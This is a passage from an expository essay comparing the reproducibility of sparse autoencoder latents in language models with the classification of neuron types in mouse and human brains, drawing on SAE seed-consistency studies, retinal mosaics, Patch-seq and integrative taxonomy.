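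To see whether real latents were combinations of this kind, the team trained another SAE, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents, on the 49,152 directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE described each direction as a sum of about four of its own. For example, it decomposed the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. It decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into components for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

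To check these decompositions, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's components and asked it to pick the original latent's label from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The components also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, so the wide SAE's latents look like combinations of the narrower one's.

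Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete set of atomic features. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several widths and choose one that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify text, the relation between width and accuracy varied across datasets.

Leask and colleagues make a stronger case against completeness than against atomicity. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the missing 45 per cent could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A zoologist can describe a tiger as a big striped cat from Asia without thinking that a tiger is made up of those properties. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE was fitted only to the SAE's weights, so it doesn't show whether the language model represents Einstein as a unit. They also note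 that the cut-off divides similarities that vary continuously. Leask and colleagues set it at 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, much as the mouse atlas used different thresholds for different cells.

But the splitter's conjecture has its own problem, because an SAE may keep splitting when there is nothing left to find. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 test by Makelov and colleagues, whose artificial activations formed two round clouds in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. Yet a randomly constructed SAE with 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best SAE with two, over a wide range of penalties. In GPT-2 small, the same researchers found a simple yes-or-no property of sentences spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no recognisable theme, so these latents look much less like discoveries than the three for base64.

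### Changing only the seed

Canonical units would also have to be unique. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The two training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed.

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction (the columns of D) and once on the directions that determine when the latents are active (the rows of U). They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity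 of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58 per cent chance of being absent from any one run, only about 1 per cent would be absent from all eight. So some latents must recur in almost every run, while others almost never do.

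The shared fraction fell when the SAE was wider or had more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the shared fraction was 30 per cent. On GPT-2, SAEs that use a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Many unshared latents had good labels, so they were not just noise, though on average their labels predicted their activity less well than those of shared latents. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on unseen passages. Its best match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably not have known about the citation latent.

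Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses. The two mouse-brain atlases agreed about as poorly at their finest level as these SAEs did, but the atlases were built from different cells using different methods. The SAEs were trained on the same model and data, so sampling cannot explain their disagreement.

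### The case for demanding consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, think this conclusion is too pessimistic. They want researchers to measure consistency between runs routinely and to design SAEs that improve it. If latents change with every run, researchers have to relabel them each time and can't easily check a published claim about one of them.

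Their argument starts from a theorem about sparse sums. Suppose that different combinations of at most k directions always produce different activations, and that the data include enough different combinations. Then any two SAEs that meet this condition and reconstruct the data perfectly with k active latents must have the same directions, apart from order and scale. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree. But it shows that having more latents than dimensions doesn't by itself make the directions arbitrary.

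Song and colleagues measure consistency as the average cosine similarity between paired latents, after the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. They first tested SAEs against known features, using artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs with the right number of latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs.

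The match between runs was worse when the SAE was too wide. With 160 latents for 80 true features, the average similarity was 0.95 to the true features but 0.77 between runs. Part of this gap arises because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matched latents, while the comparison between runs also includes the surplus ones. Still, two SAEs can both contain the right features and disagree about the rest, so a latent that fails to recur is not evidence against the ones that do.

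On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs reached about 0.80. The latents that were active most often had an average similarity of 0.96 between runs, and those active least often had 0.51. A single latent used to monitor a rare but dangerous behaviour may therefore be among the least reproducible.

Labels followed the same pattern. Song and colleagues had one language model label both features in a pair and another rate the similarity of the two labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. A label can therefore carry over to another run only when the directions match well.

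The published figures look contradictory until one compares what each of them measures.

| Study | Model | Width | Measure of agreement between seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | Share of latents with a similar direction in the other SAE | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Share with the same partner on both sets of directions | 42% |
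| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Same | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average similarity of paired latents | 0.80 |

Width probably explains much of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as SAEs get larger. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. An average also hides the poor matches. In their data, about 83 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and the rest were often unrelated.

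Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs among the most consistent designs, but Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. The two studies used different models, settings and measures, so it isn't clear which design gives the most stable latents.

More training data helps an SAE's latents settle, although the usual scores may not show it. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference after five million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at five million tokens, and label scores did not improve steadily with more data. A researcher who watched only those scores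 could stop training long before the latents had settled.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same latents. One of these conditions is that all the best solutions contain the same latents, which is the point in dispute.

Runs may sometimes agree more than a comparison of single latents shows. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones were mostly rare and had weak effects, but together they occupied much the same few dimensions in every run. Two SAEs can describe the same space along different axes, much as two maps can cover the same ground with grids at different angles. In four dimensions, two sets of perpendicular axes can be placed so that every axis in one has a similarity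 of 0.5 to every axis in the other. Under a cut-off of 0.7, none of the axes would count as shared, although both sets describe the same space. In such a case the space might be a natural unit, but the separate labels for the axes would be arbitrary.

### Designs that keep broad latents

Other researchers have tried to design SAEs that keep a broad latent, such as one for "begins with S", even when the SAE also has a narrower one for "short".

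Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training requires several reconstructions of each activation, using the first m₁ latents, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors:

‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_n‖²

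Suppose the latent for "begins with S" is in the first group and the one for "short" is not. If the "begins with S" latent were inactive on "short", the first group's reconstruction would lack the S direction and its error would rise, so absorption is now penalised. This encourages early latents to be general and later ones to specialise, as Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Flat to Hierarchical*.

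A Matryoshka SAE does not record which narrow latent belongs under which broad one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by looking for pairs in which the broad latent is almost always active when the narrow one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can find false parents. One latent was active on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Its supposed children included a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was also very weakly active on those words. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it passed the test as a parent of almost any latent.

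Cao and colleagues therefore added the condition that the directions of both parent and child must resemble that of a probe trained to recognise the inputs on which the child is active. By this test, the political latent is not a child of the time latent. They also designed an SAE that assigns most latents a parent during training and keeps a child inactive unless its parent is active.

On GPT-2 small, using 24,000 latents, tree SAEs were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs at avoiding splitting and absorption, and both were better than TopK SAEs. The tree SAEs also had many more parent–child pairs that passed both tests. But many of their latents were never active, and some of the assigned pairs still failed the added condition.

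*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the latents in a single list and changes the penalty instead. The usual penalty is calculated separately for each input, so it doesn't increase when different latents represent the same concept on different inputs. Suppose a concept occurs with strength 1 in 100 inputs. The usual penalty totals 100 whether one latent covers all the inputs or two latents cover 50 each. *C²R* adds a term that squares each latent's activations, sums the squares over a batch of inputs and takes the square root. This term is √100, or 10, for a single latent and 2 × √50, or about 14, for two. It applies fully only to latents with similar directions, because otherwise it would push unrelated concepts together.

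In SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, this reduced both splitting and absorption without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both, but they were the only design in the comparison to lose accuracy. The mathematical argument for the new penalty depends on a condition that held in 88 per cent of the absorption cases Jin and colleagues checked.

The "consistency" in this method is between inputs, not between training runs. Jin and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds and got similar scores each time, but that does not mean the same latents came back. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features with fairly similar directions. Unlike the usual penalty, which encourages splitting, this one encourages lumping.

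### Whether the hierarchy is in the model

Shi and colleagues object that training imposes the hierarchy in nested designs, so finding one afterwards does not show that the language model uses it. In a tree SAE, a child feature cannot be active without its parent, so the method guarantees that "Tuesday" activates only together with "time".

Biologists have the same problem with hierarchical clustering, which produces a tree from any data. Common descent is an independent reason to expect species to form a tree, but there is no such reason for latents. The best evidence against a strict tree comes from Bricken and colleagues. Training did not constrain how the latents in their SAEs were arranged, and the resulting families merged as well as split.

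The tree SAE's rules do not guarantee that a parent's direction will resemble the probe for its child, and some pairs fail this test. The pairs that pass therefore still provide some evidence that the broad and narrow concepts have related directions in the activations. That evidence is limited because the probe is trained on the child latent's own activity and the training loss encourages the same alignment. The tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than the TopK SAEs did, so a tree structure is at least compatible with the activations.

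As a control, someone could train the same design on artificial activations with no nested features and count how many convincing parent–child pairs it finds. If it found nearly as many as in a language model, the pairs would be weak evidence that the model has nested features.

### What recurrence rules out

A latent that appears in run after run is unlikely to be an accident of one starting point. This is useful to know because many latents do not recur. But the runs share a training objective, a dataset and a language model, and a bias in any of these would also recur. K-means splits a single bell curve in the middle nearly every time, which does not prove that there are two types. Similarly, if the objective rewards absorption, "begins with S, except for *short*" could be a highly reproducible latent.

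The SAEs being compared do not always have independent starting points. Paulo and Belrose mention a study that matched SAE latents between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. The Google DeepMind team behind those SAEs told them that all of the SAEs had started from the same seed, which may account for some of the matches. Shi and colleagues cite a similar finding by Brzozowski and Chung (2026) about archetypal SAEs, a design known for its stability. All the runs began from the same initial directions, so they matched perfectly before training. The design had no advantage when the starting points were independent.

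Researchers can also deliberately make latents recur from one SAE to the next. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) trained a series of SAEs with about 65,000 latents each. After each round, they kept the latents that most influenced the model's predictions, copied the directions that determine when those latents are active into the next SAE, and froze them. A core of 197 latents remained after seven rounds. Copying ensured that these directions were present in the next round, but not that they would again rank among the most influential. The core is a reasonable shortlist of useful latents, but it cannot show how many of them an SAE trained from scratch would have found.

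Retraining the language model as well as the SAE gives stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues trained two language models of the same design and an SAE on each. They paired each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activity on the same text was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' individual neurons, so most of the latents are probably not peculiar to one model. They acknowledge that the latents could still come from the SAE method, if it produces them "in some consistent way".

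Barez and colleagues advise researchers to report how stable their latents are across seeds, and to present them as one valid approximate decomposition among several. Stability is worth reporting because it is easy to measure, and low stability is a clear reason not to rely on any single label. But high stability cannot show whether a latent reflects a feature of the model or a bias of the method, no matter how many seeds the researcher tries, because every run has the same bias.

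## Measuring the same neurons in several ways

Repeated clusterings of transcript counts can all share a bias from sequencing, just as repeated SAE runs can share a bias. Electrodes and microscopes have biases too, but they are unlikely to have the same ones. If gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour all separate two groups of neurons at the same boundary, that boundary probably isn't an artefact of one method. Biologists call independent measurements that agree converging criteria, and the best example in the brain sciences is the mouse retina.

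### Forty-odd types of ganglion cell

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output neurons are called ganglion cells, and their axons form the optic nerve. Researchers can project any pattern onto a retina in a dish, so they can sort ganglion cells by function, meaning which patterns make each cell fire. Some fire when a light comes on, others when it goes off, and some only when something moves in a particular direction.

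Tom Baden and colleagues found at least 32 functional types of mouse retinal ganglion cell in 2016. *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses* still uses their scheme, which sorts cells into 46 groups, 32 of ganglion cells (four of them uncertain) and 14 of amacrine cells in the same layer. Bae and colleagues counted 47 ganglion cell types by shape in 2018, Tran and colleagues counted 46 by gene expression in 2019, and Goetz and colleagues counted 42 in 2022 from the light responses of 1,859 cells. *Molecular signatures of retinal ganglion cells revealed through single cell profiling* puts the total at more than 40 by either function or genes.

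Matches between individual types are better evidence than similar totals, because two methods could each find 46 groups but divide the cells quite differently. *Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina* (Krieger, Qiao and colleagues, 2017) describes the alpha cells, which have large cell bodies, thick axons and wide dendrites. Researchers already knew three types from their responses to a step of light: one kept firing while the light was on, one kept firing while it was off, and one fired briefly when it went off. Krieger and colleagues recorded from mice whose alpha cells were visibly labelled and found the missing combination, a type that fires briefly when the light comes on. They described all four by function, structure and molecular signature. The paper on the large-scale dataset also reports that functional, molecular and anatomical descriptions align well for several groups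 of ganglion cell, including the alpha cells, but not for all groups.

Shape alone can recover many types that researchers first described in other ways. In *Eyewire II*, a reconstruction of mouse retina, experts identified 24 known types of ganglion cell from their branches. Researchers had named some of these types after their response to light and others after melanopsin, a light-sensitive protein. *Cell ontology in an age of data-driven cell classification* describes a similar result for bipolar cells, which carry signals from the light receptors towards the ganglion cells. Clustering 25,000 bipolar cells by gene expression gave 15 types. The researchers then used marker genes to find cells of each type under the microscope, and found that the clusters reproduced the classical types and divided some of them further.

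Functional types are harder to identify consistently across animals. In *Non-parametric Physiological Classification of Retinal Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina*, Jouty, Hilgen and colleagues (2018) recorded about 1,000 ganglion cells at a time and found the major known types. But the results varied substantially between retinas, so a functional cluster in pooled data might partly reflect which retina its cells came from.

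### Why cells of one type keep apart

Retinal researchers can also test whether cells belong to one type by looking at how they are spaced, which does not depend on how similar the cells are. Duda, Block and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spatial distribution and functional integration of displaced retinal ganglion cells* that the cell bodies of one type of ganglion cell are regularly spaced and their dendrites cover the retina without gaps. Cells of different types are placed more or less independently of each other, so a ganglion cell's nearest neighbour almost always belongs to another type. The usual explanation is that every part of the visual field needs a cell of each type. If all the cells that detect upward motion were on the left side of the retina, a mouse could not see upward motion in half of its visual field.

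Kozlowski, Hadyniak and Kay (2024), in *Retinal neurons establish mosaic patterning by excluding homotypic somata*, worked out how ON and OFF starburst cells, two types of amacrine cell, become spaced apart. As the retina develops, each starburst cell's dendrites touch the cell bodies of neighbours of the same type and keep them out of the area the dendrites cover. This depends on a surface molecule called MEGF10. This is the sort of mechanism that Boyd's theory of natural kinds requires, and it acts between cells of the same type before anyone measures or clusters them.

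Clustering by genes or light responses does not use the cells' positions, so their spacing can confirm or contradict the clusters. Cells of the same type are spaced apart from each other, but not from cells of other types. If a researcher has mistaken two types for one, some cells of the supposed type will sit side by side, disrupting the regular pattern.

The test is much weaker at detecting the opposite mistake, splitting one real type in two. If a researcher divides a real type by tossing a coin for each cell, both halves will pass, because the cells in each half are still spaced apart, as all the cells of the original type were. To detect the error, the researcher has to check whether cells in one half are also spaced apart from cells in the other, which would not be the case for two real types. Rockhill, Euler and Masland summarised the pattern in retinal neurons in the title of a 2000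 paper, *Spatial order within but not between types of retinal neurons*.

### Recording and sequencing the same cortical cells

In the cortex, neuroscientists have mostly relied on Patch-seq. An experimenter presses a fine glass pipette against a neuron in a slice of living brain, injects pulses of current and records how the cell responds. Meanwhile, dye from the pipette fills the cell's branches, so that its shape can often be traced later. The experimenter then sucks out the cell's contents and sequences its RNA to find which genes are active.

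In 2020, Nathan Gouwens and colleagues at the Allen Institute applied Patch-seq to more than 4,200 inhibitory neurons from mouse visual cortex and reconstructed the shapes of 517. Cells of the same t-type usually lay at a similar depth, fired in a similar way and had similar branches. The differences between t-types were sharp in some cases and gradual in others. The team combined the three kinds of data into 28 joint types, and at that level each kind of data could predict the others fairly well. There were far more t-types, 57 of which had at least ten cells even after a later quality check. Thirteen of the joint types are somatostatin cells, and these agree reasonably well with Agmon and Barth's ten cortical supertypes.

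*Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex* (Scala, Kobak and colleagues, 2020) also included excitatory neurons. The team recorded from more than 2,000 cells, of which 1,329, from 266 mice, passed the first quality check. They compared each cell's gene expression with the average for every t-type in seven reference datasets, assigned the cell to the best match, and discarded cells that matched poorly. The remaining 1,227 neurons covered 77 of the 90 t-types in the region. About half had enough dye for the team to reconstruct their branches.

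The broad families, such as Sst, Pvalb and Vip, differed clearly in shape and firing. Scala and colleagues could usually guess a cell's family correctly from the ten cells most similar to it electrically. The main exceptions were two families of excitatory neuron, ET and IT, which overlapped strongly. ET cells send axons out of the forebrain, while IT cells send them to other parts of the cortex and forebrain. Someone using only electrical recordings might have lumped these two families together, although Weis and colleagues had found that L5 ET cells were one of the few groups with a distinct dendrite shape. Scala and colleagues separated the families most cleanly by using shape and electrical behaviour together.

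Within a family, variation was more continuous. Among Vip cells, the membrane's response time to current decreased gradually from one t-type to the next. Among Pvalb cells in layer 5, those with small bushy axons, wide axons and tall axons occupied different corners of a map of gene expression, with intermediate shapes in between. Scala and colleagues measured how much each pair of t-types in the same family differed in gene expression and in electrical behaviour. Across 200 pairs, the two differences had a correlation of 0.60. Among IT cells, differences in gene expression and in depth had a correlation of 0.70.

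They compared the tree of cortical cell types to a banana tree, which has a few big leaves, rather than an olive tree, which has many small ones. Each leaf is a family of cell types, separate from the other families but without natural divisions inside it. Their own data include exceptions to both parts of this description. Chandelier cells, whose axons contact other neurons at a particular spot, matched t-types that stood apart from the rest of the Pvalb family in gene expression. The Sst and Pvalb families were not completely separate either, because a t-type between them was also intermediate in shape and firing.

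These correlations do not mark boundaries. If genes control a neuron's electrical behaviour, a gradient in gene expression will produce a gradient in that behaviour. Several criteria together support a boundary only if each shows a gap or an abrupt change at the same place. Scala and colleagues found such agreement between families, but rarely within them.

Patch-seq could also have hidden some gaps between types. The pipette collects less RNA from some cells than from others and can pick up material from nearby cells, so a neuron may be assigned the wrong t-type. Such errors make the averages of neighbouring t-types look more alike. The team removed the worst cases and repeated some recordings at body temperature, with similar results. Noise might explain a few blurred boundaries, but it is unlikely to produce smooth trends in firing, shape and depth.

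Other experiments suggest why a neuron's properties occur together. *Position-independent emergence of neocortical neuron molecular identity, connectivity and function* (2025) describes mice that lack the gene *Eml1*, in which some cortical neurons end up below the cortex. The misplaced neurons kept their molecular signatures, had coherent electrical properties and sent axons to appropriate distant targets. Gene expression, firing and long-range wiring therefore seem to depend more on the cells themselves than on their location. This strengthens the case that broad types are clusters of properties, but it does not show that the finer t-types are equally robust.

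### The spacing test in the cortex

Francis Crick suggested in 1983 that types of cortical neuron might be arranged in regular patterns, as in the retina. In *Spatial transcriptomic data reveals pure cell types via the mosaic hypothesis*, Wang, Koch and Sümbül (2024) tested this idea on a published map of the mouse brain. The map shows where individual cells sit in thin slices of tissue and which genes they express, and labels each cell by cluster, supertype and subclass. *Cell Reports* published the study in 2025.

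Suppose that cells of one type have a density of ρ per unit of area, and that a cell has on average N(r) others of its own type within a distance r. If the cells lie at random, N(r) should be ρπr². Statisticians convert the count back into a distance:

L(r) = √(N(r)/πρ)

L(r) equals r when cells are placed at random and is smaller when they avoid each other. With 100 cells of a type per square millimetre, random placement would give each cell an average of about 0.79 neighbours of its own type within 50 micrometres. If the average is only 0.4, L is about 36 micrometres instead of 50.

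Wang and colleagues modelled avoidance with the Strauss process, which multiplies the probability of a pattern by a factor γ for every pair of cells closer together than a chosen distance. The pattern is random when γ is 1, and close pairs never occur when γ is 0. They compared L for the real cells with L for simulated patterns, and corrected for the number of clusters they tested.

The data had several weaknesses. A slice has some thickness, so cells at different depths can look closer together than they are. Software decides where each cell ends, and some cells get the wrong label. A wrongly labelled cell can be anywhere relative to the real members of the type, so labelling errors will usually hide avoidance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only clusters that were common enough and had enough confidently labelled cells. All the inhibitory clusters and most of the excitatory clusters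 they tested showed avoidance. The avoidance disappeared when they merged clusters into supertypes and subclasses.

A simple calculation shows why merging would have this effect. Suppose that a supertype contains m equally common types, that no cell has another of its own type within a certain distance, and that the positions of different types are independent. Within that distance, a cell has no neighbours of its own type but the usual number from the other m − 1 types, so the total is (m − 1)/m of what random positions would give. With two types it is half, and with ten it is 90 per cent, which would be hard to tell from random in noisy data.

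The loss of avoidance when clusters are merged into supertypes is more informative than the avoidance itself. If a real type had been split at random, the cells in each cluster would also avoid one another, but they would still do so after the clusters were merged. So at least some supertypes seem to contain more than one type. The loss also helps to rule out the explanation that cells avoid one another only because two cell bodies cannot occupy the same place, since that would keep cells apart in a supertype as well.

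Neurobriefs' *Brain Cell Types Might Be Real After All* (2026) suggests, based on the spacing test, that the apparent continuum in gene expression could be technical noise. The test doesn't show this, because it did not look for gaps in gene expression. Suppose neurons repelled their neighbours more strongly the more similar they were, with no sharp cutoff in similarity. If an analyst cut a continuum of such neurons into segments, the cells in each segment would keep apart, and the effect would fade as the segments were merged. Nobody has shown that cortical neurons behave like this, but the published pattern would look much the same if they did.

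### Whether to stop at supertypes

Agmon and Barth argued that supertypes are the lowest useful level for classifying cortical somatostatin cells, while Wang and colleagues found evidence of finer types within supertypes, but the two positions are less opposed than they seem.

The spacing test covers only clusters with plenty of confidently labelled cells, which are probably the most likely to replicate. Fewer than half of the clusters in French and colleagues' comparison replicated. So many of the clusters that passed the spacing test may be real even if many untested ones are not.

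The right number of types could also lie between the number of supertypes and the number of clusters. Suppose a supertype has six clusters that are really three types, each split in two. All six would pass the spacing test. After merging, a cell would have two-thirds as many close neighbours as random positions would give, and noise in the data might hide that difference. This would match the result that Wang and colleagues report, but the correct count would be three. Testing whether cells in each pair of clusters avoid each other would help to settle the count. Pairs that did could be merged, and there would be good reason to keep the others separate.

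The two sides also want types for different purposes. Agmon and Barth care about what neurons do in a circuit. In the retina, spacing is obviously connected to function, because each type signals something different about the image. Nobody knows what purpose spacing would serve in the cortex. Cells in two clusters could each recognise their own kind during development and still do the same job in the adult. A developmental biologist might then count the clusters as two types, and a physiologist might count them as one.

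Wiring data have started to address the functional question. Gamlin and colleagues (2025), in *Connectomics of predicted Sst transcriptomic types in mouse visual cortex*, used a large electron-microscope reconstruction, which shows the connections between neurons but not which genes they express. They trained classifiers on the shapes of Patch-seq neurons, then used the classifiers to predict the joint type of inhibitory neurons in the reconstruction. Among Martinotti cells, the somatostatin cells with axons that climb to the top layer, the predicted types differed in which neurons they contacted and in how much myelin insulated their axons.

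This supports splitting somatostatin cells into the 13 joint types, which are close to the supertypes, but not into the 38 cortical clusters. The wiring is also less independent of the classification than it seems, because the team identified the types by shape, and an axon can only contact cells that it reaches. Two groups with axons in different layers would necessarily have somewhat different partners. The finding would be stronger if the types also differed in which cells they contacted among those within reach.

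Spacing is not a reliable test of neuron types everywhere in the brain. *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus* reports that a neuron's nearest neighbour there is often of the same functional type, and that some types occupy separate areas. The superior colliculus therefore lacks the retina's regular arrangement, even though it receives signals directly from the retina. It seems more likely that the rule about spacing doesn't hold there than that these types are not real, as a lumper could argue. The absence of regular spacing is therefore only weak evidence against a type, even though its presence is good evidence for one.

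### Where the measurements disagree

Different criteria can sort the same human neurons into different groups. In *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions*, Planert, Mittermaier and colleagues (2025) recorded from brain tissue that surgeons had removed from 23 people with epilepsy. They recorded up to ten neurons at once, so they could stimulate one and see which others responded. Of 1,479 excitatory neurons in the upper layers, 901 met all the requirements for classification.

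The team measured 15 electrical properties of each cell and clustered the cells by these properties. A statistical test supported four groups, and k-means gave four groups very similar to those. The largest group, with 445 cells, had slowly rising electrical spikes. Another 293 cells needed a strong current to fire, 136 had fast spikes, and 27 tended to begin with two spikes in quick succession. On a plot, the groups were broad and partly overlapped.

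An earlier study had divided such neurons into five t-types. To compare the two schemes, Planert and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a cell's t-type from eight electrical properties and applied it to their own neurons. Cells from all four electrical groups were spread across most of the predicted t-types. The most common prediction was FREM, which the classifier assigned to 39 per cent of all the neurons, including 67 per cent of the double-spiking cells and 43 per cent of those that were hard to excite. Planert and colleagues concluded that the electrical groups did not correspond to the t-types in any simple way.

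That conclusion is weaker than it would be with Patch-seq, because nobody sequenced these cells. The classifier was right only 64 per cent of the time on the original study's data, so some of the scatter must come from its mistakes. But its modest accuracy is also informative, because eight electrical properties should have identified each t-type more reliably if each had its own way of firing.

The electrical groups did correspond to differences in other properties. Cells that were hard to excite had the longest dendrites, and cells with fast spikes had the shortest. When the team clustered 66 neurons by shape and electrical behaviour together, 71 per cent stayed with most of their electrical group, though this is partly because both clusterings used electrical data. Wiring is a better check because it was not used to define the groups. Connections ran from cells with fast spikes to hard-to-excite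 cells in 21 per cent of the pairs tested, and in the other direction in 12 per cent. This difference remained when the researchers compared averages for individual patients.

It is unclear whether these neurons have four types or five. Groups cut from a gradient could show the same agreement, and connection strength varied more within the groups than between their averages. Planert and colleagues suggest that the electrical groups may be functional states or gradients that run across the t-types. If so, both schemes would describe real variation, and neither would be a finer version of the other. A lumper and a splitter disagree about how finely to divide one tree, but these two schemes may not fit on one tree.

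Even within one dataset, different measurements can give different numbers of types. In *Pyramidal cell types and circuit organization of the mouse insular cortex*, Jongbloets, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,130 excitatory neurons and found 21 types by dendrite shape, 12 by electrical behaviour and nine by the source of their local inputs. Although the counts differ, a neuron's shape often predicted its inputs, its electrical properties or where its axon went. When the team reduced the number of shape clusters to 14 or fewer, the clusters mixed cells from different layers.

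The shape types that Jongbloets and colleagues found look more distinct than those of Weis and colleagues, who found mostly a continuum in the visual cortex. The two studies examined different brain regions, but they also used different tests. Jongbloets and colleagues showed that their clusters were stable with more than 800 cells and that a classifier could recover them with about 84 per cent accuracy. Segments of a continuum can pass both tests, whereas Weis and colleagues looked for gaps between clusters.

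### How the stimulus changes a neuron's profile

A single criterion can also give conflicting results when it is measured in different ways. Yang (2026), in *Flexible Cellular Phenotypes Retain a Shared Type-Level Organization across Response Regimes*, reanalysed the recordings of Gouwens and colleagues, who had given most cells three kinds of stimulus: a long pulse of current, a slowly rising ramp and a very brief pulse. Yang described each cell's electrical behaviour separately for each stimulus, then asked whether cells that resembled each other under one stimulus also did so under another.

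The distances between pairs of cells agreed only loosely across stimuli, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.43. On average, fewer than one of the 15 cells most similar to a given cell under one stimulus was still among its 15 nearest under another. Some of this disagreement is noise. When Yang split the responses to the long pulse into two halves and compared them, only about three of the 15 nearest cells matched. That is still several times the overlap between different stimuli, so the choice of stimulus also matters.

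Relations between t-types were more stable. Yang averaged the cells in each of 57 t-types and measured the distances between the averages. Distances from different stimuli correlated at 0.46 to 0.66. Pairs of t-types that were far apart in gene expression also tended to be far apart electrically. About 10 per cent of the 1,596 pairs changed their relative distance a lot from one stimulus to another.

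Part of the extra stability comes from averaging, which removes noise whether or not the groups are natural. When Yang used only ten cells for each t-type, the correlations fell to between 0.33 and 0.55. Averages over segments of a continuum would also keep their order from one stimulus to the next. The study therefore gives good reason to trust the general layout of the t-types, but not to think they have sharp boundaries. A paper reporting "electrical types" should also specify the stimulus, because a different one might have grouped individual cells differently.

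Classifying neurons by function works well in the retina but has been much less helpful in the cortex. According to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, researchers there found that most cortical neurons are generalists. They could still tell which part of the cortex a neuron belonged to from its pattern of responses. Lorenzo Posani, one of the researchers, compared this to a map of voters' opinions, which has clear regional clusters but looks mixed when one zooms in. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* notes that the analysis could be combined with methods that identify cells by their genes. Until someone does this, it remains possible that t-types differ in function in ways the experiments have missed.

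### How many criteria a species needs

Integrative taxonomy combines several kinds of evidence, and taxonomists have argued about what to do when the evidence conflicts. Padial and colleagues distinguished two policies in *The integrative future of taxonomy* (2010). Under integration by congruence, a taxonomist recognises two species only if at least two kinds of evidence, such as DNA and body shape, separate them. Under integration by cumulation, one good line of evidence is enough, and others may be added later.

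Suppose a taxonomist uses five independent criteria, each with a 5 per cent chance of separating two populations that are really one species. Under cumulation, where any one criterion is enough, the chance of a false split is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Now suppose each criterion has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Under congruence, where all five have to agree, the chance of recognising two real species is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Cumulation therefore tends to split too much and congruence to lump too much, especially for young species in de Queiroz's gray zone.

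Criteria are rarely independent. Two genes inherited together, or two measurements of the same skull, count as little more than one piece of evidence. Schlick-Steiner and colleagues recommended in 2010 that when criteria conflict, taxonomists look for an evolutionary explanation instead of going with the majority. For example, two frogs that look alike but differ in their DNA may be separate species that live in similar conditions. Diet or climate may explain a difference in appearance without a difference in DNA.

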